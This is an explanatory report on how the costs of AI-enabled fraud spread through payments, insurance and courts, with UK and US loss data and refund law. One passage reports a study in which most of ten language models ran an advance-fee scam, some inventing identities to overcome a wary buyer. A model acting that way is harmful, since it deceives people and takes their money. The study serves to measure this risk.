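# How the costs of AI-enabled fraud spread through payments, insurance and courts

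## How does fraud cost people who were never defrauded?

Fraud is the taking of money or property by deliberate deception, such as shopping with stolen card details, inventing an insurance claim or forging a document for a lawsuit. It is AI-enabled when the offender uses artificial intelligence for part of the deception, for instance to clone a relative's voice or produce a photograph of a car accident that never happened. Such tools make deception cheaper. People who were never deceived also pay for fraud, because banks, insurers and courts deal with its consequences using money that comes from account holders, shops, policyholders and taxpayers.

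UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts the two main kinds of payment fraud separately in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Unauthorised fraud is a payment made without the account holder's permission, as when a thief buys goods with stolen card details. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, includes two situations in its *authorised push payment fraud* definition. The payer may have meant to pay someone else, such as a solicitor whose bank details a criminal has swapped in an email, or may have paid the intended recipient for a sham purpose, such as a non-existent investment. The definition excludes card purchases through a merchant.

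### Stolen money and used-up resources

Suppose a fraudster takes £1,000 from a pensioner. Economists call this a transfer, because the fraudster gains what the pensioner loses. A refund from the bank is another transfer, which moves the loss from the pensioner to the bank without reducing it. But if a bank employee spends a day tracing the payment, that time is used up and nobody else gains it.

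*Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) applies this distinction in an estimate for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. It leaves out bank refunds, insurance premiums and insurance payouts, but counts the hours insurers spend issuing policies and processing claims, along with police time, court sittings and jurors' working days. It also counts the stolen money, although the fraudster's gain strictly speaking offsets the victim's loss, because cost-of-crime studies don't treat criminals' gains as a benefit to society.

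Fraud cost England and Wales an estimated £14.4 billion in the year to March 2024. About £3.7 billion of that, roughly a quarter, went to fraudsters. Most of the rest was the cost of prevention, investigation, and victims' distress and lost work. These figures are rough, and those for businesses are especially rough because only 533 firms in the underlying survey had suffered fraud and could put a cost on it.

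For following the cost through payments, insurance and courts, a sum with four parts is the most useful:

**total cost = losses + prevention + harm to honest users from checks + cost of deciding disputes**

Losses consist of the stolen money and the victim's distress and lost time. The money is counted once, no matter how many times it moves afterwards. Prevention covers staff, software and training. Fraud checks harm honest users through verification friction, meaning the time and effort the checks take and the transactions they refuse. The cost of deciding disputes ranges from handling a complaint at a bank to holding a full trial.

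Official totals tend to omit the burden on honest customers whose payments banks block, and the cost of civil courts. Cornwell and Watkins have no cost heading for the first and leave out the second for lack of evidence. Stricter checks reduce fraud losses but add friction for customers, so a firm that considers only its own losses and security budget may check more than its customers would want.

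### What the cost studies found

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure these costs separately. The UK Ministry of Defence requested it after widespread disbelief at a government-commissioned report that put the national cost of cybercrime at £27 billion a year.

Anderson and colleagues divided the cost of crime to society into direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Direct losses are what victims suffer, including the time they spend restoring their accounts. Indirect losses, such as trade lost to distrust, fall on society because a type of crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. Defence costs cover prevention, including both security products and the nuisance they cause, such as an important email landing in the spam folder. The researchers recorded criminals' revenue separately because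 it can be tiny beside the damage. They compared this to a thief who strips the lead from a church roof, earns a handful of cash and leaves a repair bill of tens of thousands.

The balance between the headings turned out to depend on the crime:

- Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred pounds or dollars a year, and defence and enforcement cost much less than the amount stolen.
- Payment card fraud and similar offences cost a few tens. Defence costs roughly matched the losses, and business forgone out of fear of fraud came to several times as much.
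- Purely digital crimes, such as fake antivirus software, earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen. Indirect and defence costs were at least ten times that.

Spam is the most lopsided case of defences costing more than criminals earn. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

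The card fraud result matters most here, but it has the weakest support and is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Anderson and colleagues put online card fraud at $4.2 billion a year worldwide, compared with $10 billion from consumers' loss of confidence and $20 billion from merchants' caution. For the merchant figure, they assumed that a competent online shop turns away good orders worth 2% of its sales. They chose 2% after discounting a higher number from a company that sells fraud screening, then scaled the British result up to the world. They marked both indirect figures as highly uncertain and did not total their table because they feared people would quote the sum without the caveats.

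The 2019 successor, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found the same overall picture. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value over the seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for more things electronically. Total fraud can therefore reach a record while the loss per pound spent falls. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (2016), a survey in six EU countries, also found that spending on protection far exceeded victims' losses, and that victims lost time more than money.

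Defence does not always cost more than the crime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), of which additional defence spending makes up only about a fifth. The paper leaves out indirect costs because estimates of them rely too heavily on judgement. The Home Office figures suggest that the ratio of defence spending to losses depends on who the target is. Businesses in England and Wales spent about £3.6 billion protecting themselves against fraud and lost about £0.5 billion to it, though a survey of this kind easily misses the few enormous frauds. Individuals lost £3.2 billion, while the financial industry spent about £0.9 billion protecting them.

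### How checks go wrong

Every fraud check makes two kinds of mistake. It treats some honest payments, claims or exhibits as fraudulent (false positives) and accepts some fraudulent ones as honest (false negatives). How often each occurs depends partly on the quality of the check and partly on the base rate, which is the share of all payments, claims or exhibits that are fraudulent.

If one in a thousand payments is fraudulent, 100,000 payments include 100 frauds. A bank runs a check that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments. It stops 90 frauds and misses 10, but it also stops 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. About 92% of the 1,089 payments it stops are honest, even though the check sounds accurate.

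If fraud doubles to 200 payments, the same check stops 180 frauds and 998 honest payments, so the number of honest payments stopped barely changes. Honest customers suffer much more when the fakes get better. If convincing forgeries mean that the bank can keep catching 90% of frauds only by stopping 3% of honest payments, the number of honest payments it stops triples to about 3,000, even with no increase in fraud attempts. The check's alarms are more reliable where fraud is common. If one in ten payments were fraudulent, about 91% of the payments the original check stopped would be frauds.

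### Who ends up poorer

The law determines who must pay a loss first, but someone else often ends up poorer once prices have adjusted. Who ends up poorer is called the economic incidence of the loss. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's competition regulator of the time, takes the principle from the study of taxes, where sellers do not necessarily bear a tax "levied on" them. When a £10 product costs £1 more to supply, customers bear the whole increase if the price rises to £11, and the firm's owners bear it if the price stays at £10. Usually the new price is somewhere between the two. Pass-through is the share of an added cost that a firm recovers from its customers, through higher prices or through worse terms such as lower interest on savings.

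How readily customers leave is the first influence. In a market with many competing sellers, theory gives a simple formula:

**pass-through = s / (s + d)**

Here *s* is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 1, customers pay 75p of each £1 of added cost. If all buyers would stop buying at the slightest price increase, sellers bear the whole cost. People who cannot do without a bank account or compulsory car insurance pay most of it themselves.

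How much of a cost firms pass on to customers also depends on whether it hits every firm or only one. A single firm with higher costs risks losing customers to rivals if it raises its price, and under perfect competition it cannot raise it at all. When all firms face the same cost, customers have no cheaper rival to switch to. RBB Economics found that in many models stronger competition makes firms pass on more of a shared cost, although the result depends on how demand responds as prices rise.

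Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate*, measured how much Staples, an American chain of office-supply shops, raised prices when its own costs rose and when costs rose across the industry. The work was done during a court fight over Staples' planned merger with Office Depot. They compared monthly prices and costs for 30 products across about 500 Staples stores, and used Office Depot's costs to separate changes that hit both companies from changes that hit Staples alone. A 10% rise in Staples' own costs raised its prices by about 1.5%, while a 10% rise across the industry raised them by about 8.5%. The merging companies objected that 17 of the 30 products were pens, but a second set of products, which their own expert had matched, gave nearly the same result. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to banking, but theory predicts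 that companies pass on more of a cost increase when it hits their whole industry, and that pattern probably holds for banks too.

Customers should therefore bear most of the cost of a general rise in attacks, or of a refund rule that binds every bank, while the extra losses of one bank with unusually poor controls should fall mainly on its shareholders. The standard theory of pass-through deals with costs that grow with the number of payments, as refunds do, rather than costs like that of a detection system, which stay much the same however many payments pass through it.

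Even a few pence of fraud cost per customer can feed into prices in a market where firms like prices ending in 99p. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (Arduini, 2026) proves that such habits leave expected pass-through unchanged in a simple but general model. Most small cost increases then have no effect on prices, but occasionally one raises a price by a whole step.

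Liability rules also affect reported losses. British banks reported falling card losses after 2008, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the fall came from banks pushing liability onto merchants and cardholders. Losses shifted in this way still occur, but the merchants and cardholders who bear them may not report them.

### One stolen £1,000, three routes

The sums below are invented, apart from the £1,000, which stays the same throughout.

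A caller with a cloned voice persuades a bank customer to send £1,000. The bank refunds the money, as UK rules now require for many authorised push payment (APP) frauds, and spends £100 of staff time on the case, so it loses £1,100. If every bank faces similar costs and recovers 80% of them, customers, including the victim, pay £880 through higher charges or poorer interest rates, a fraction of a penny each. Shareholders pay the remaining £220.

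**An insurance payout.** This time the caller deceives a small firm that has insurance against fraud. The firm bears the first £250 under its policy, and the insurer pays £750 and spends £100 on examining the claim. Most of the insurer's money came from other policyholders before the theft, because insurers build expected claims into their premiums. If claims exceed the forecast, the insurer's owners cover the gap until premiums rise to match. Costs spread in much the same way when the claim itself is invented, exaggerated or supported by false evidence, with the insurer losing first and honest policyholders next.

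Suppose a bank refuses to refund a £1,000 payment and produces a recording in which the customer seems to approve it. The customer sues, saying the recording is fake. Each side spends £800 on lawyers and an expert, and the hearing uses £400 of court time, funded by court fees and taxpayers. The dispute therefore costs £2,000 to settle who bears a £1,000 loss, and other litigants wait longer for a hearing. The bank passes its share of the bill mostly to its customers, as it does with refunds. The court can also reach the wrong judgment. If it accepts a fabricated recording (a false negative), the customer permanently loses the £1,000 and may owe some of the bank's legal costs. If it rejects a genuine one (a false positive), the bank repays money it did not owe, and its other customers help cover that loss.

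## How much of today's fraud is due to AI?

The caller who stole £1,000 with a cloned voice has costs to cover, as any business does. Whether a scam pays comes down to a short sum:

**profit = attempts × (success rate × average take − cost per attempt) − expected cost of getting caught**

The last term is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the criminal would then lose. Scams differ in which part of the sum they try to improve. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 102,054 reports to Scam Tracker, a public Better Business Bureau website, into 18 recurring scripts. Some scripts serve to reach as many people as possible, some to persuade a high share of those they reach, and others to take a large amount from each victim.

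### What AI changes in the sum

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, showed in 2012 how much a scam depends on the effort each potential victim requires. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* concerns emails that offer a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa, a story so familiar that most recipients laugh at it. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes time, and the scammer earns nothing from a person who writes back for a week and then loses interest. Herley argued that the absurd story helps the scammer because the people who still reply are the ones most likely to pay.

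Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that everyone who pays loses $500.

| Email | Replies | Payments | Takings | Profit at $15 a conversation | Profit at 10 cents a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 20 | $10,000 | −$5,000 | $9,900 |
| Absurd | 50 | 10 | $5,000 | $4,250 | $4,995 |

When each conversation costs the scammer $15, only the absurd email makes money. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the believable email becomes the better choice, and twice as many people lose $500. Software can therefore increase the number of victims without being more persuasive than the person it replaces, if it is cheap enough that the cost of talking to sceptics no longer matters.

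*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) measured how cheaply language models can run a scam. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten widely available models play a seller on Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions were plain and never used the word "scam". Each model held 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, from trusting to wary. The same model also played the buyer, so no real people or money were involved.

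The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mostly let the buyer pay on delivery instead, which makes the scam harmless. When the seller played along, the three less wary kinds of buyer paid 87% to 92% of the time. The wary buyer, who wanted evidence of an identifiable person, paid 21% of the time, and some models got past even that demand by inventing an identity. Recognising the scam didn't reliably stop a model. Squire found signs of recognition in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them.

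These success rates are weak evidence about human victims, because Squire instructed the buyers to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. The cost is more informative. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, including the buyer's side, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. One $70 fee would cover more than 4,600 such conversations. Real people would take longer to persuade, but the fee would still cover the cost even if it were many times higher.

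A gang that replaces workers with AI saves less if those workers were forced labourers than if they earned an ordinary wage. Squire cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

A gang also needs somewhere to receive the money, usually a "mule" account in the name of someone it has recruited or tricked. Defenders can use AI of their own to find these accounts. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models bots that pose as victims until the scammer reveals an account, which a bank can then close. Like the targets Herley's scammer wanted to avoid, the bots waste the gang's time, but they also make it lose accounts. In the paper's simulations, scamming stops being profitable once enough of the apparent victims are bots.

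AI therefore most clearly lowers the cost per attempt, which is the main limit on the number of attempts. Its effect on the success rate is harder to predict. Cloned voices and fake celebrity endorsements may persuade more people, but a gang that can approach everyone will also reach many who never pay. The average take could rise if software keeps up a false friendship for months. The risk of getting caught probably changes least, although BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say criminals also use deepfakes to open bank accounts. Both companies sell fraud detection, and they wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report.

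### Reported losses in 2025

UK Finance recorded £1.28 billion of payment fraud losses in 2025, up 4% from 2024. The number of cases rose 11% to 4.06 million. The whole increase in losses came from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which rose 19% to £576.4 million, while unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million. Investment scams rose 40% to £221.5 million and accounted for about two thirds of the rise in APP losses.

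Card fraud has become more frequent, but the average case is smaller. When a thief uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, the average loss is now £132, down from £300 in 2016. UK Finance attributes this pattern to the one-time codes that banks now ask customers to enter. Criminals have to trick people into giving up the codes, and they get less from each case. Cheaper attempts could also produce this pattern. Card fraud came to about 5.7p per £100 spent, down from 8.4p in 2016.

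UK Finance sorts losses by scam type, payment method and where the scam began, but not by whether the criminal used AI. The FBI started to count AI separately in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26%. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) referred to AI, and they involved $893 million (4.3% of losses).

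| Type of complaint | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

Investment scams made up 71% of AI-related losses. Victims attributed only $30 million of these losses to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment. They attributed about $5 million to scams that use the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, although these two scams are the standard examples of AI fraud.

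The FBI's label is crude because it depends only on whether a complaint mentions AI. A victim who unknowingly chatted with a language model would not mention it, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud are in this position. Someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading robot" would mention AI, even if the fraudster had typed every message by hand. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but nobody has measured either.

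The FBI's announcement, which HSToday published as *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, called cryptocurrency and AI-related complaints "among the costliest". Losses from complaints involving cryptocurrency were almost 13 times the $893 million from complaints mentioning AI. About three quarters of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, so blaming AI for the whole amount would ignore the role of a payment method that is fast and hard to reverse.

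Reported losses are also only a fraction of the total. Satyam and colleagues cite figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, showing that consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, up from about $12 billion in 2024. Including unreported losses, the FTC estimated the 2024 total at up to $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. That total is about seven times what Americans reported to the FBI.

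The $6.3 billion is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor of seven, so it isn't a new finding about AI, and AI's share remains 4.3%. However much fraud goes unreported, that share changes only if victims of AI scams report more or less often than other victims.

The payments industry's figures for 2025 are harder to use. Visa called scams the largest category of consumer payment fraud and detected about $1 billion of them in the second half of the year, according to Payments Dive (2026), but that total includes scams with and without AI. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* reports that some frauds that rely on technical weaknesses declined over the same months. Losses from criminals guessing card details by automated trial and error, for example, fell 16% from a year earlier.

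Verafin, a Nasdaq subsidiary, estimates that worldwide losses to "AI-enabled or tech-assisted" scams reached $14.3 billion in 2025, up 19.6%. "Tech-assisted" could include scams that use no AI, yet the whole category made up only about 2.5% of the £430 billion (roughly $570 billion) that Verafin estimates consumers worldwide lost to fraud. Losses in the category grew twice as fast as fraud losses overall but accounted for only about 5% of the year's increase.

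Companies that sell fraud detection have a commercial reason to stress AI, and they often measure something other than losses. BioCatch found 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions, while banks confirmed 7% more APP frauds. Both figures may be right, since most attempts fail. UK Finance also has an interest, because it represents banks that have to refund victims and want technology and telecoms companies to share the cost.

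### Which scams grew

Scams that depend on impersonation are shrinking in the UK, though they should be growing if cloned voices and faked video calls were pushing up losses.

| APP scam | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £109.4m | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% |
| Purchase (goods never arrive) | £51.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% |
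| Romance | £17.8m | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% |
| Police or bank impersonation | £90.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m | −18% |
| Invoice and mandate (altered bank details) | £68.8m | £43.1m | £41.3m | −4% |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £37.2m | £36.9m | −1% |
| Chief-executive fraud | £4.8m | £11.9m | £5.6m | −53% |

In 2025, losses to both kinds of impersonation and to invoice scams were the lowest since UK Finance's comparable figures began in 2020. Chief-executive fraud, in which a criminal poses as the boss and orders an urgent payment, fell to a record low of 197 cases, although its losses were slightly lower in 2020. Cases of police and bank impersonation have dropped by 80% since 2021. Losses in the top four rows of the table were record highs.

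Banks' defences explain much of this split. When a criminal poses as a bank or a supplier, a check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account can reveal a mismatch, and an on-screen warning may remind the customer that a real bank never asks for such a transfer. Neither helps much against an investment scam, where the victim trusts the company they are paying. These scams also often begin with small payments that look normal.

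The fall in impersonation losses therefore doesn't prove that AI has made no difference, because criminals may be making many more convincing calls while banks stop more of the resulting payments. But it does show that better fakes don't automatically lead to higher losses.

By contrast, in the United States, losses to government impersonation among people aged 60 and over doubled in a year, from $208 million to $413 million, and complaints nearly doubled. Criminals can use the same voice-cloning software in both countries, so the software alone cannot explain why such scams grew in one and shrank in the other. Differences in payment systems, bank checks and reporting must matter a good deal. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about 1% of US losses to government impersonation across all ages.

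Cloned voices usually arrive by phone, so data on where scams begin might have been another test of AI's role, but too many losses have no known origin. In a subset of UK cases, the share of APP losses that started with a call or text fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, while the share with no known origin rose from 4% to 24%. If most of those losses began with a phone call, the apparent fall disappears.

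The growth in investment and romance scams is more consistent with the use of AI. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, which falling labour costs should encourage. Other explanations also fit. Criminals whose impersonation scams stopped working may have switched to scams that are harder to block, and since October 2024 compulsory refunds have given many UK victims a stronger reason to report.

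UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, but people can take years to accept that an investment or a relationship was fake. Part of the rise in 2025 therefore comes from scams that began earlier, when the available AI was much weaker.

### How large AI's share could be

A fraud can involve AI without being caused by it. Suppose a romance scammer who used to write his own messages now has a language model write them. If he deceives the same people and takes the same amount, all of his income comes from AI-enabled fraud, but AI has added nothing to the losses. Measuring what AI has added requires an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without it, and no source of loss data contains such an estimate.

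The FBI's figures show how much the answer depends on that missing estimate. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT, released that November, made fluent machine-written text available to everyone. They then rose to $20.9 billion in 2025. Three guesses about what would have happened without AI give very different results:

- If losses had stayed at their 2022 level, AI would account for all $10.6 billion of the growth since then, which is half of the 2025 total.
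- If they had kept rising by about $3 billion a year, as they did from 2020 to 2022, they would have reached $19.4 billion. AI's contribution would be about $1.4 billion, or 7%.
- If they had kept growing at the earlier rate of 57% a year, they would have reached almost $40 billion, and AI would appear to have halved fraud.

The last result is implausible because the pandemic had pushed people online, and such growth could not continue. The first is almost as implausible because it assumes that cryptocurrency, social media advertising and the scam compounds would have stopped adding to losses in 2022.

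A similar calculation for the UK gives a lower ceiling. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams grew by £193 million between 2022 and 2025. If AI had caused all of that growth, it would account for about 15% of UK payment fraud in 2025. AI's share could be higher only if it also added to losses from other types of fraud, for example by keeping impersonation fraud from falling further.

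The FBI's 4.3% is a reasonable minimum for AI's involvement in US fraud, because many victims would never notice that AI was used. The true share could be several times larger. Based on the data, the share of losses that would not have happened without AI could be anywhere from almost zero to about 15% in the UK, and from almost zero to about half in the United States. The upper figures assume that AI caused all the growth, but fraud was already growing quickly before AI tools spread. A share between 2% and 15% seems most likely in both countries, but this is an untested judgement based on weak evidence.

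This judgement also applies to 2025. The models in Squire's test date from late 2026, and losses from any long investment or romance scams that use them may not appear in the banks' figures until 2027 or later.

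## Who pays for a fraudulent payment, and how does the loss reach fees and prices?

Banks apply the same refund rules whether or not the criminal used AI. Refunds depend on how the money left the account. If a criminal buys a television with an American's stolen card number, the cardholder will usually get the money back, but an American who is talked into sending the same amount by bank transfer often won't.

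### When a thief uses a card

A card payment involves the cardholder, the bank that issued the card (the issuer), the shop, the shop's bank (the acquirer), and a network such as Visa or Mastercard, whose rules bind the banks. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $200 headphones online.

1. The cardholder notices the payment and reports it. US law limits what she can lose when someone else uses her card. The limit is $50 on a credit card. On a lost or stolen debit card it is also $50 if she reports within two business days, but a slower report can cost her $500 or more. Many issuers waive even the $50.
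2. The issuer refunds her.
3. The issuer can then reclaim the $200 from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. This reversal is a chargeback.
4. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence that the real cardholder placed the order. If it fails, it has lost both the money and the headphones, and it usually owes its acquirer a fee.

If the headphones cost the shop $180, it needs the profit from nine honest sales to make up for one theft. Chargebacks also enable first-party fraud, which is fraud by a firm's own customer. For example, a cardholder keeps the headphones and denies ordering them.

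When a thief uses a card in person at a modern chip terminal, the card's issuer normally bears the loss. Online, the shop normally bears it, unless the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity, for instance with a one-time code, in which case the issuer does.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows how these rules divide the losses in practice. The US central bank surveys every debit card issuer with more than $10 billion in assets. Multiplying the total fraud rate by each party's share gives the loss per $100 spent:

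| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 3.0 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Issuers | 4.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Cardholders | 0.1 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Total | 7.8 cents | 17.6 cents |

Debit card fraud more than doubled relative to spending, yet issuers' losses hardly changed. Shops and cardholders bore about 97% of the increase. Online shopping explains much of the shops' share, since payments made without the physical card grew from 9.6% of transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. The cardholders' share is harder to explain because they have legal protection, though refused claims are one possible reason.

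AI can't have contributed much to this rise, because the fraud rate climbed steadily from 2011, and 2023 was the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

### When the customer sends the money

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers from US consumer accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for the rule, explains in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Banks must refund such transfers, subject to the debit card limits above. Carelessness doesn't weaken the customer's claim, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

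Suppose a caller with a cloned voice pretends to work for the customer's bank. If he persuades her to read out a confirmation code and then moves the money himself, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank owes her a refund. If he instead gets her to press "send", perhaps with the same lie, the transfer is authorised and the bank owes her nothing under Regulation E.

The distinction has some logic. In the first case the bank let a stranger into the account, while in the second it carried out its own customer's instruction. The bank also has nobody it can easily reclaim the money from. A card issuer can seek repayment from the shop, but a scammer has usually emptied the receiving account within hours.

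Zelle, a payment service owned by seven large US banks, has become the main test of this rule. Its transfers arrive within seconds and are generally irreversible. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *A Fast and Easy Way to Lose Money* (2024) examined refunds at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, which together handled 73% of Zelle payments in 2023. That year the three banks refunded 12% of the payments customers disputed as scams, up from 5% in 2022.

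The 12% is a share of disputed payments, not of the money lost. Refund rates varied widely between banks, from 24% at Bank of America to 4% at Wells Fargo and 2% at JPMorgan. JPMorgan's category included disputes over goods and services, so part of the gap may come from record-keeping. Between 2021 and 2023 the three banks rejected scam disputes worth about $560 million.

The law required the banks to refund unauthorised payments, but they refunded only 38% of the payments that customers disputed as unauthorised in 2023, down from 62% in 2019, leaving more than $100 million unpaid. The Senate investigators could not tell whether the banks had broken the rules or had misclassified scams as unauthorised payments. JPMorgan told them that its staff cannot change a claim's category once the claim is resolved, and that some of the refused claims showed signs of first-party fraud.

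Across disputes of every kind from 2019 to 2022, the three banks refunded 47% of the disputed value on credit cards and 36% on debit cards, compared with 26% on Zelle. The banks pointed out that the products have different uses and rules, but a customer paying a stranger still has good reason to prefer a card.

### Rules and refunds in late 2026

Zelle's rules go somewhat further than the law requires. Since June 2023, member banks have had to refund victims of some scams in which the criminal poses as a bank, a government agency or an existing service provider. According to the Senate subcommittee, these refunds totaled $18.3 million in the first six months, or roughly 15% to 20% of scam disputes on the network.

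PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) gives a more recent figure that looks much better, and is 22 percentage points above the full recovery rate for victims who report elsewhere. The figure doesn't show that banks' treatment of Zelle scams has improved since 2023, because it is a share of victims rather than of disputed Zelle payments. Victims may also be more likely to contact their bank when they think they have a good claim.

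Congress has shown little sign of requiring refunds. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee advanced bills to give banks more freedom in fighting payment fraud (PYMNTS, *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills*, 2026). Its members clashed over whether federal standards should replace state ones. A month later, the committee's Republican majority supported letting banks hold deposited funds longer but declined to make them pay for authorised scams (Pape, *GOP fraud plan*, 2026).

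New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, in August 2025, after the CFPB dropped its own case against the company that March, as Fortune (2025) reported. James accuses the company of deceiving customers by advertising Zelle as safe while leaving out safeguards it knew about, which she says allowed criminals to steal more than $1 billion. Her case doesn't depend on interpreting Regulation E broadly enough to cover authorised payments.

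In July 2026 a New York judge let most of these claims go ahead. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) notes that the judge had to assume the allegations were true and made no finding that Zelle broke the law. Stempel reported for Reuters that Zelle conceded it still keeps the fees it collects on fraudulent transfers. The company plans to appeal and says reports of fraud on its network have always been exceptionally low.

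James's other case, against Citibank, concerns wire transfers, which people often use for large sums. Courts have traditionally applied a different law to them, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that, under Article 4A, liability for an unauthorised wire depends on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. In January 2025, a federal judge ruled that Regulation E covers certain parts of a wire that a consumer orders online. Citibank appealed, and the appeal judges seemed receptive to its arguments in April 2026, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) listed the case as undecided in May.

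The outcome will affect how far banks can use contracts to shift losses to customers. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes customers responsible, as far as the law permits, for all transfers requested in their name, "whether or not authorized". No contract can waive rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the clause protects the bank much less where Regulation E applies. A win for James would help only people whose wires were unauthorised. Victims who sent the money themselves still struggle in court. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reported that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a man's suit against Citibank over nearly $4 million lost to a romance scam.

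Citibank's November 2026 update added terms about customers who let an AI agent act for them. Under Regulation E, a payment by someone the customer gave access to generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If courts treat software the same way, a customer whose shopping agent pays a fake store would bear the loss. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation over such payments.

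Better deception can move losses towards victims or towards banks, depending on how criminals use it. According to Help Net Security's summary, Visa's threat report describes criminals using AI to pressure people into authorising payments themselves, which in the US leaves most victims with the loss. But PYMNTS's *Instant Payments Shift Fraud Liability Into Real Time*, drawing on research paid for by the payments company Block, puts unauthorised fraud at 71% of US incidents and losses, after a year in which authorised fraud was more common. Both accounts could be true, because unauthorised fraud can also involve manipulation, as when a caller tricks someone into giving up a code. In the UK the distinction matters less to victims, because banks must refund many authorised scams too.

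### From losses to prices

Shops already cover part of the cost of card fraud through the fees they pay to accept cards. The acquirer deducts a fee from each sale and passes a large part of it, called interchange, to the issuer. Federal rules cap interchange on debit cards from large US banks at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with a small extra allowance for fraud prevention. The 0.05% is based on issuers' fraud losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023).

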